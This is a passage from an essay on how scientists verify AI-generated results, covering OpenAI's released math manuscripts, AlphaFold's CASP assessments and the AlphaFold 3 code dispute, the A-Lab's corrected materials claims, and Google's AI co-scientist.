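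Aaronson calls the idea that companies should leave open problems alone "totally untenable". He argues that anybody may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a company that people hate, and that opponents have not explained how the wider public would benefit if AI companies held back. He compares the association's complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those strange identities. But he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. He expects practical benefits only once people understand the new ideas.

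His argument answers the complaint that nobody asked for the work, but it has little bearing on who should bear the work of checking it. Ramanujan's letters gave Hardy plenty to verify, but Hardy could decide how much time to spend on them and could write back with questions, whereas the OpenAI papers have no author to write to. Avigad and colleagues call the release "astonishing and important mathematics" and in the same sentence accuse it of "a remarkable disregard for readers". They cite OpenAI's own unit distance result, which nine outside mathematicians had helped to explain, as an example of a release done well.

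### What others have confirmed since

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the zeta result six weeks later, since it implies that the zeta function has no zero with real part above 7/8. OpenAI's manuscript makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. The Riemann hypothesis does not cover those, but Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of the corresponding hypothesis for them, produced by a rival company's model. OpenAI's theorem would therefore still hold even if someone found a mistake in the 199-page manuscript. OpenAI also claimed that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps. Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had proved this again.

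Xie used a lemma from one of the manuscripts, about a simple type of three-layer logic circuit, to derive a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers. This does not show that the lemma is correct, but anyone who relies on it now has a reason to check it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that mathematicians have also begun to hold seminars and write their own expositions, and describes the release as potentially a large body of knowledge, "subject to the verification and correction of individual results".

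### More papers than referees can read

At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting those that needed more computing. If two referees each spent two full weeks on every manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take 2,888 weeks, or more than fifty years, of full-time work. Two weeks is probably optimistic, because some of the manuscripts run to 170 pages or more, and Lee points out that long technical papers can take years to review.

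Some papers would be laborious to check whatever their length. One unformalised manuscript claims to settle which members of a family of objects in topology exist. Xie estimates that checking it requires going through about 1,700 lines of calculations, and one step involves 23,384 unknowns. The paper has a section on reproducibility but includes no code.

Mathematicians expect the people who sign a paper to understand it and to have checked it, so a referee is usually at least the second person to go through the argument carefully. Hadari and Koberda write that one of them, while giving a journal a quick opinion on a paper in September 2026, came to suspect that AI had written all of it. The disclosure at the end was too vague for him to tell whether the named author had read the paper line by line. For many of OpenAI's manuscripts, the referee may well be the first person to read the whole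 proof. Each paper therefore takes a referee longer, and there are far more papers.

The manuscripts also depend on one another. The 62-page proof about equations with solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three arguments had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. With ten such arguments, it would be about 60%. The three withdrawals show how this dependence can cause problems, although OpenAI found out within a day, before many people could have built on the papers.

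Critics will read the most famous results first, as Xie did. A mistake in an obscure manuscript could then go unnoticed for years while other people and other models cite it. Longino's norm of uptake concerns how a community responds to criticism, so it gives no guidance about claims that nobody has had time to criticise. Ten years without objections is some evidence in favour of an ordinary published paper, because specialists have probably used it, but the same lack of objections to one of the 722 manuscripts may only mean that nobody has opened it. OpenAI acknowledges this in its catalogue, which marks the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked".

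Terence Tao had warned in August that mathematics could go from a scarcity of proofs to an overload, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He expects mathematicians to have a lasting role in deciding which results matter. On this view, the community can leave most of the manuscripts unread and check one properly when somebody wants to use it, which would avoid most of the fifty years of refereeing. But somebody still has to track which results depend on unchecked ones, and OpenAI's records are not yet good enough for that.

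AGMAI's rule on formalisation would probably save referees more time than any of its other rules. When a result has a complete Lean proof, outsiders can check the proof by computer and spend their own time on the statement. For the zeta result, that means reading nine lines instead of 199 pages. According to OpenAI, 419 manuscripts still lack a formal proof of their main result. The company produced 300 such proofs before or soon after the release, so it is in a much better position to formalise the rest than the mathematicians who would otherwise have to referee them.

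## AlphaFold: blind tests, a closed server and released code

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A predicted shape can't be proved correct the way a theorem can in Lean. Somebody has to measure the real shape, which can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours, using a neural network that nobody can read as a set of rules. Biologists still accepted it quickly, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. Much of this trust comes from a test run independently of DeepMind.

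### How CASP works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about new structures they expect to publish soon. The organisers release the sequences, teams send in predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the measured ones. Anyone can enter. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, assessors cannot make predictions in the part of the contest they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. Teams must also describe their methods in an abstract if they want the assessors to recognise their work.

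This blind test gives a developer little room to exaggerate its system's performance. The developer does not choose the targets or score the answers, and its model cannot have memorised unpublished structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 experimental groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets for the 2024 round, and 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions. The assessors need only the predicted coordinates, so they can score a program without seeing how it works.

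The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted backbone over the measured one and calculates the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 88% within 2, 95% within 4 and 99% within 8, the score is (70 + 88 + 95 + 99)/4 = 88. GDT_TS ignores the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often bind other molecules, so a high score does not guarantee that a structure is good enough for designing a drug.

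AlphaFold 2 entered CASP in 2020. The best prediction for each target that year had a median score above 90, and the organisers credit AlphaFold 2 with the jump. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said that it had "largely solved" the problem. Later rounds have mostly supported this for single proteins. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because the remaining differences between predicted and measured structures are about as small as the uncertainty in the measurements. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, every target's overall fold was correctly predicted by at least one team in 2024. An assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

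### A confidence score for every residue

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own errors, giving each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. LDDT measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction match those in the measured structure, and the p stands for "predicted". The network learned to estimate this score during training, so it can give one for a protein that nobody has measured. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) gives the usual thresholds. Above 70, the backbone is generally right, although some side chains may be out of place. Above 90, the structure is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

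Suppose a biologist wants to know which part of a 300-residue enzyme binds its target. In the predicted structure, residues 45 and 120 are on opposite sides of a groove, and both have confidence scores of about 95. Residue 260 is also near the groove, but in a loop that scores 45. She would probably mutate residues 45 and 120 first. If either mutation stops the enzyme from binding its target, she has evidence about the groove that does not come from AlphaFold. She would not plan an experiment around the loop's position, because a low score often means that a region has no fixed shape. The score is also local, so two halves of a protein can both score 95 even if the prediction has them at the wrong angle to each other.

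The score helps her decide which parts of the prediction to doubt, but it does not explain why the network put residue 45 beside the groove. It still gives her some reason to trust or doubt the prediction, and outsiders can test how good that reason is. In 2024 CASP gave teams about 8,040 predictions for each of many targets and asked them to pick out the most accurate. On the targets where the choice mattered, the structure chosen using AlphaFold 2's own scores was typically about 0.02 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The structure chosen by one of the best outside programs was typically about 0.05 worse. AlphaFold 2's scores were the best guide to the accuracy of its own structures, which is slightly awkward for independent criticism. But the evidence for this came from measured structures, so nobody had to take DeepMind's word for it.

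DeepMind had also released AlphaFold 2's code, which let critics study the network itself and not just the finished predictions that CASP scores. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University built OpenFold, a version that others can retrain. The group trained OpenFold only on one common protein shape, the alpha helix, and found that it could still predict the rough geometry of another, the beta sheet.

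### AlphaFold 3 behind a server

On 8 May 2024 DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs presented a successor, AlphaFold 3, in *Nature*. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein). On a standard benchmark, the model placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method that also had to find the binding site.

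*Nature* published the paper without the code. Scientists could use the model only through DeepMind's website, and only for non-commercial work. According to the biotechnology news site GEN, they could make ten predictions a day, later twenty, and had to choose ligands from a fixed list. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper, asked repeatedly for the code but did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not let him review the revised version.

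Dunbrack and nine others, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Its most specific complaint was that nobody outside the companies could test the paper's claim that the model could predict how new drug-like molecules bind, because the server would not accept them. The daily limit also ruled out large studies. The AlphaFold 3 team had published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but the letter estimated that turning it into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

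*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, that it considers biosecurity in those cases, and that pseudocode helps others to reproduce the work. Biosecurity does not explain this case very well, because John Jumper, a senior author, had reportedly said that the companies consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes a commercial reason from DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who said the company wanted to avoid "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

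The journal's better argument, made in an editorial, was that companies fund most research and never submit much of it to peer review, so journals should encourage them to publish. AlQuraishi replied that *Nature* was holding academics to a stricter standard than companies. According to the letter, this amount of disclosure would have been fine for an announcement on a company website. The letter seems right to me about what the referees could check, since without a usable model they had to rely largely on the companies' own test results.

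Outsiders could still test the closed model blind, because CASP needs only predictions. The 2024 round was under way that summer, and Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* used structures from the public server. For single proteins, AlphaFold 3 did slightly worse than the best team, which had built its own method around earlier AlphaFold technology. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the overall gain over AlphaFold 2 as modest.

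### The release and the rebuilt versions

After more than 500 people signed the letter, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, notes that the licence covers only non-commercial use and that scientists must apply for the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Approval took two or three days. Critics still needed DeepMind's permission to run the original, but once they had the weights they could choose their own tests.

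Other groups were building their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Masters and colleagues credit two of them, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, with matching its accuracy. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes a third, which AlQuraishi's group worked on. These versions are good evidence that the published method works, because people outside DeepMind got similar results with it. They are weaker evidence about any particular structure, because they were trained on much the same public data as AlphaFold 3 and may well share its errors.

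### Altering the binding site

Masters and colleagues used the runnable models to test whether their predictions follow the physics of binding. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. The team replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, and finally with residues as unlike the originals as possible. They gave each altered sequence to AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

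| Residues in the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | All four found the right binding position |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold kept ATP in the site; the other two still favoured it |
| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | The models still put ATP in the original site |

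The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because the altered site has no room for ATP or repels it. Some predictions had overlapping atoms. The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first looks, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind there.

The models' training data included CDK2, so the team repeated the test on MEK1, whose structure with this ligand was not in the data. Three of the four models again left the ligand almost where it had been. The team then altered 285 complexes in the same three ways and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the model put 78% of the ligands in the right place before any change, and still put between 42% and 52% in the original place afterwards. Including the unaltered versions, the test took 1,140 predictions. At ten a day, these would have taken 114 days on the server, even if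 it had accepted every ligand.

Masters and colleagues think that the models' inputs explain much of this. The models look up related sequences and known structures, and changing a few residues probably doesn't change the search results. But the models do respond to some chemistry. When the team added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to a protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, although in the simulations it was still bound 81% of the time.

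These results give chemists a good reason not to rely on AlphaFold 3 alone to predict whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding. No test on unaltered proteins would have revealed the problem. However, the comparison is with simulations, not with measurements of the altered proteins, and few biologists would replace a whole binding site at once.

### 557 structures that the developers had not seen

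James Fraser and Brian Shoichet, who co-wrote the open letter, later helped to run the kind of test on new molecules that the server had prevented. Their laboratories had been looking for drugs against Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and had determined the structures of hundreds of molecules bound to it. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, used 557 of these structures, all unpublished. Unlike in CASP, the same people held the answers and ran the models, but the developers could not have trained the models on the answers.

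AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. Boltz-2, a newer open model, placed 52% that closely, and DOCK3.7, an older kind of program that fits a molecule into a fixed protein structure using rules inspired by physics, placed 41%. The central claim that critics could not check in May 2024 held up fairly well on this protein. The models did worse when the protein had to change shape. In 20 cases a loop in the protein swings open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings.

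Jumper had told Fortune (2024) that the model's confidence scores were highly correlated with accuracy. On Mac1, the correlation was weaker than that suggests. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect AlphaFold 3 prediction, the correct one has the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One flexible molecule had a confidence score of 86.4, but AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-2 and DOCK3.7 all got it wrong.

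When AlphaFold 3 made a large error, the other models often made a similar one, so consulting a second model would not always have helped. The sizes of AlphaFold 3's and Chai-1's errors had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and the docking program DOCK3.7. A chemist who wants a second opinion may therefore learn more from DOCK3.7, even though it is wrong more often.

### From a success rate to the next prediction

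A chemist cannot tell from the 70% success rate on Mac1 whether a particular new prediction is right. Predictions with high confidence scores are more likely to be right, but they can still be wrong. If a project depends on one structure, somebody still has to determine it experimentally or test a consequence of it, as the biologist did by mutating two residues.

The 70% may not hold for other proteins either. Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike those in its training data as on similar ones. But up to 326 of their earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cut-offs, so the training data probably included the protein even when it included no similar molecule. Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledges that AlphaFold 3 performs poorly on a benchmark designed to include pockets, as well as ligands, unlike those in the training data.

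CASP's results vary just as much from one kind of target to another. The best methods are close to the limit of measurement for single proteins, but most predictions of RNA structures are poor unless a similar structure is already known. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of the protein complexes were very hard, especially antibodies attached to their targets, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. Some categories are also small. The 2024 round had eight antibody complexes, too few for a precise success rate. Laboratories can supply only structures they have measured, so proteins without a fixed shape are likely to be under-represented.

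### A closed successor and a new round of CASP

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a proprietary drug-design system. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of the unfamiliar-structures benchmark and produces 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions for antibodies. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details".

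Isomorphic ran these tests itself, on benchmarks whose answers were already public. It also reports that IsoDDE located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon, but other scientists had already found that pocket by experiment. Outsiders cannot alter a binding site and see what IsoDDE predicts, or check how much its training data overlaps with the tests. The company published the results in its own technical report, which is roughly where the letter said AlphaFold 3 belonged without its code. Readers are less likely to mistake a company report for reviewed science, but they also learn less from this one than from the *Nature* paper. Isomorphic could still enter a blind test without releasing its model, although CASP would expect a description of the method.

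DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team, Randolph reported in August in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, though the database and server remain available. DeepMind also has ties to CASP, whose website lists Jumper as a scientific adviser. According to boboviz (2025), a forum user relaying a report by the news site STAT, the company made a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about a year. Neither tie gives DeepMind control over the targets or the scoring, but a contest that judges developers would be safer with other sources of money.

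For the 2026 round, the organisers chose categories in which deep learning has done badly, including antibodies, RNA, drug-like ligands and proteins that change shape. The results conference opened in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, Xinhua, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody and other immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their answers. The report comes from the supercomputer centre and gives rankings but no accuracy figures, and a team can come first in a hard category while getting many of its structures wrong.

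## The A-Lab: a robot laboratory's claims of new materials

CASP's assessors compare predictions with structures that other people have measured, but the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, took its own measurements and used software to interpret them. In November 2023 its builders announced in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), the materials scientist Basita Das says a chemist can make perhaps one or two new materials in five years. Other chemists soon disputed the announcement, and in January 2026 the journal published a correction that dropped the word "novel" and lowered the count to 36. The episode shows in unusual detail how outsiders can overturn software's conclusions.

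### From a database to a powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that needed little human help. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals. A program selected entries with no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of measured crystals, and kept those that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, 146 of which should survive in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

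For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the software identified more than half of the product as the target, the lab stopped. Otherwise it tried another recipe, using what it had learned about which ingredients react with each other. The lab tested 355 recipes and reported that 37% had produced their targets.

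### How the software read the X-rays

The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives: λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and 2θ is the angle through which the beam turns. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a peak for each spacing. The position of a peak gives the spacing, and its height depends on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

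Chemists usually cannot read a structure directly from the peaks, so they start with a candidate structure, compute the pattern it would produce, and adjust details such as the spacing until the computed curve is as close as possible to the measured one. This is called Rietveld refinement. For a mixture, they add up the patterns of several compounds and estimate how much of each is present. The method tests only the candidates they supply, so even an excellent fit does not rule out a different structure that fits equally well.

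At the A-Lab, a neural network proposed the candidates. The team had trained it on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. A second program carried out the refinement. The team had trained it by trial and error, rewarding it whenever it reduced a single number that measured the overall mismatch between the curves. Szymanski and colleagues say in their supplementary notes that they trained this program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound. This training set was probably too narrow, because the 58 targets contained 33 different elements. When the automatic fit was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand.

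### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted his objections on X soon after the paper came out. According to Chemistry World, Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him and suggested a fuller analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 43 compounds: the 41 credited to the A-Lab and two that people had made after the robots failed.

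Leeman and colleagues worked from the plots that the A-Lab team had published, one for each success, showing the measured pattern, the computed curve and the difference between the two. They used a program that converts graphs into numbers. It had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so they added the difference to the computed curve to recover the measured values. They then ran their own fits in GSAS-II, the open-source software that the A-Lab had also used. They acknowledge that their data were worse than the originals and that somebody could improve on their fits.

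Of the 43 compounds, seven had made up less than half of their samples, so they had missed the A-Lab's own threshold. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of the other 36:

- In 18 cases the fit was very poor, often missing large peaks altogether.
- In 24 cases the claim depended on a particular arrangement of atoms for which the pattern gave no evidence.
- In eight cases the structure that the team had fitted was not the one it had predicted.
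- In three cases the compound was already in the literature.

The poor fits show why a single mismatch number is unreliable. A missing peak can raise the number as much as slightly misshapen peaks do, but it may mean that the whole structure is wrong. Crystallographers therefore look at the plot as well as the number, and check whether the structure makes chemical sense.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had made three of its targets as predicted, but other people had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

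### One compound worked through

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate in a cubic grid. The two oxides can mix in any proportion. The Materials Project predicted an ordered compound, Mg₃NiO₄, with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In a disordered crystal of the same composition, each metal site has a three-in-four chance of holding magnesium rather than nickel.

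An X-ray pattern can distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one. In the ordered crystal, layers whose only metal is magnesium alternate with layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel, so the arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms, the width of the cube. In the disordered crystal, all these layers are alike on average, so the arrangement repeats every 2.1 ångströms. By Bragg's law, X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, a common laboratory wavelength, produce a peak at about 43° from the shorter spacing, which both crystals have, and a peak at 21.1° from the longer spacing, which only the ordered crystal has.

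The A-Lab's diffraction pattern has no peak at 21.1°. The structure file the team published with it also describes a disordered compound, although the paper claimed the ordered one.

The width of the cube shows roughly how much nickel the sample contained. It falls almost linearly from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value was 4.20311, and (4.214 − 4.20311)/(4.214 − 4.1718) is about 0.26, so about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as the recipe intended. But the sample, which people had reground and reheated after the robots' attempt, belonged to a series of mixtures that chemists had studied for decades. The A-Lab paper's supplement now cites a 1992 study in which chemists made most of the series.

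This kind of mistake starts in the database. The calculations behind the Materials Project put a whole atom on every site, because they cannot easily represent a site that is three-quarters magnesium. The database can therefore contain an ordered version of a well-known disordered crystal that nobody has made in that form, and a program looking for new materials may select that version as a target.

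### When the peaks cannot decide

Magnesium and nickel are easy to tell apart by X-ray diffraction because nickel has many more electrons. But in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, which the A-Lab also claimed, the tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each, so the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical patterns. Chemists had reported the disordered version in 1986 as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which is the same formula halved. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's pattern with this known compound and some tin oxide.

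Their fit does not prove that the tin and antimony were disordered. But a paper that claims a new material needs evidence against the known materials that could have formed instead, and powder diffraction could not provide it in this case. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have shown ordering lies at 9.3°, below the 10° at which the A-Lab's scans started.

Leeman and colleagues apply a version of Occam's razor, arguing that if known materials explain a pattern, there is no need to infer a new material. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns. The software had made several variants of one compound and treated them as new compounds because their compositions differed.

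### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He agreed that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This evidence does not answer the main objection, because a known disordered compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the predicted ordered one.

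Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. They explained that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because they had included it in the training data by mistake. The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

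The original version said that 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before, to the best of the team's knowledge. The corrected supplement lists earlier work on the same or closely related compounds for 38 of the 42 targets that it does not class as failures. Leeman and colleagues had already judged that the published evidence for the other four was too poor or ambiguous to show that the A-Lab had made them. So it is hard to identify any compound that the A-Lab both made and discovered.

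The two sides still give very different success rates, largely because they count different things.

| Source of the count | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | Targets reported as made, including disordered versions | 41 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Targets made as predicted, even if already known | 3 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Targets made as predicted and new to science | 0 of 58 |
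| Corrected paper, 2026 | Targets confirmed by hand, including disordered versions | 36 of 57 |

Leeman and colleagues do not count disordered versions because ordering can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and usefulness as a catalyst. The A-Lab's definition seems reasonable for testing whether robots can make a given composition, but the 2023 paper claimed discoveries, and making a disordered compound that chemists already know is not a discovery.

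Some of the disagreement is about what was in the sample. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two leftover ingredients and two known compounds. One of those compounds was the disordered version of the target, which counts as the target by the A-Lab's definition. In their analysis, it made up 21% of the sample, well short of half. The corrected paper says that a satisfactory fit to each of its 36 successes has to include the target, but that many samples also contain prominent by-products.

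Whether a material is new to science depends on the date of the claim and on how different it must be from known materials. One of the three compounds that Leeman and colleagues accepted, CaFe₂P₂O₉, was reported as a natural mineral in a paper published after the A-Lab team first submitted its own. When two salts can mix in any proportion, chemists may disagree about whether a 10% mixture and a 20% mixture are different materials. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims a new material to say how it differs from known ones and to give evidence for that difference.

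### What the critics needed

To check the A-Lab's claims, Leeman and colleagues needed the measured patterns, the structures the team claimed to have found, and a standard shared by other crystallographers for comparing the two. They did not need the A-Lab's robots, neural networks or permission, and they did not have to work out why the software had reached its conclusions, because they could draw their own from the measurements. Palgrave could name a missing peak, and anyone with the right training could look for it in the published plot.

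The critics had to trace graphs because they lacked the original numbers and the instrument's settings. In 2023 the team published patterns only for its successes, so outsiders could look for false successes but not for targets that the software had made but failed to recognize. The corrected paper's data include fits made with and without human help, so readers can now see more clearly what the software did by itself.

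The community's response was much slower than the criticism. The paper had passed peer review, and its claim of novel materials remained in *Nature* for more than two years after Palgrave's first posts. The A-Lab team eventually met Longino's norm of uptake, first by defending its claims and then by changing them. The team has also changed its method for reading X-ray patterns. Dairaghi reports that its newer framework flags ambiguous results for a human expert.

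### GNoME's list of crystals

The A-Lab team had checked its targets against a database from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported that GNoME learned from crystals of up to four elements but could also predict crystals of five or six. Critics of GNoME's predictions had much less to examine, because nobody can measure a crystal's diffraction pattern until somebody makes it.

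They could still ask whether the predictions were new and made chemical sense. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined DeepMind's claims and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the list and found the same ordering problem as in the A-Lab's targets. They add that the GNoME paper does not mention compositional disorder.

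Laboratories cannot check the list by making every compound on it. At the A-Lab's pace of about two compounds a day, making all 2.2 million would take nearly 3,000 years. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in the field, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which laboratories had made only several hundred. Researchers therefore have to choose a few candidates and examine them closely. Joseph Montoya's team at the Toyota Research Institute did this in 2024 with a different AI model. According to Dairaghi, the team picked six of the model's predictions, tried to make them, and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

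## AI co-scientist and Kosmos: hypotheses and reports in biology

The chemists who criticised the A-Lab had X-ray patterns to examine. An AI system that proposes an explanation in biology may give its critics only text. What they can reasonably demand depends on whether that text is a suggestion or a finding. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in early 2025, suggests hypotheses for scientists to test. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific presented in November 2025, analyses a scientist's data and writes up the results, linking each statement to code or a published paper.

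### How the co-scientist ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents, which are programs with separate tasks, all running on Google's language model Gemini. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding an existing drug that stops a certain kind of leukaemia cell from growing. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly through simulated debates. Another reviews them using web search. A third compares them in a tournament, and a fourth rewrites them to improve them. The system looks for patterns in the wins and losses and uses them in the next round.

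Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Under the usual chess formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent longer on a problem. But Gemini picks the winners, so a high rating shows only that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis over others.

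In a small test by Google, biomedical experts who had set 11 of the goals ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models, without knowing which was which. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, this is weak evidence that experts prefer its ideas.

### How bacterial DNA borrows tails

The co-scientist's best-known result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail through which it injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA use phages to move between cells. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, a 2019 paper from José Penadés's group, explains that these stretches, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, leave the chromosome when a suitable phage becomes active and travel in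 particles made of phage proteins. The islands can carry genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance. One kind, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but needs tails from phages.

A given tail fits only some bacteria, so biologists wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to so many species. Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London found by experiment that the elements can take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species. Before publishing this, the group asked the co-scientist how the elements had spread. According to a BBC report quoted on Slashdot, the system returned a list two days later with the same explanation ranked first, and nobody in the team had shared the finding. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) quotes Costa calling the hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results", which had taken the group several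 years to reach.

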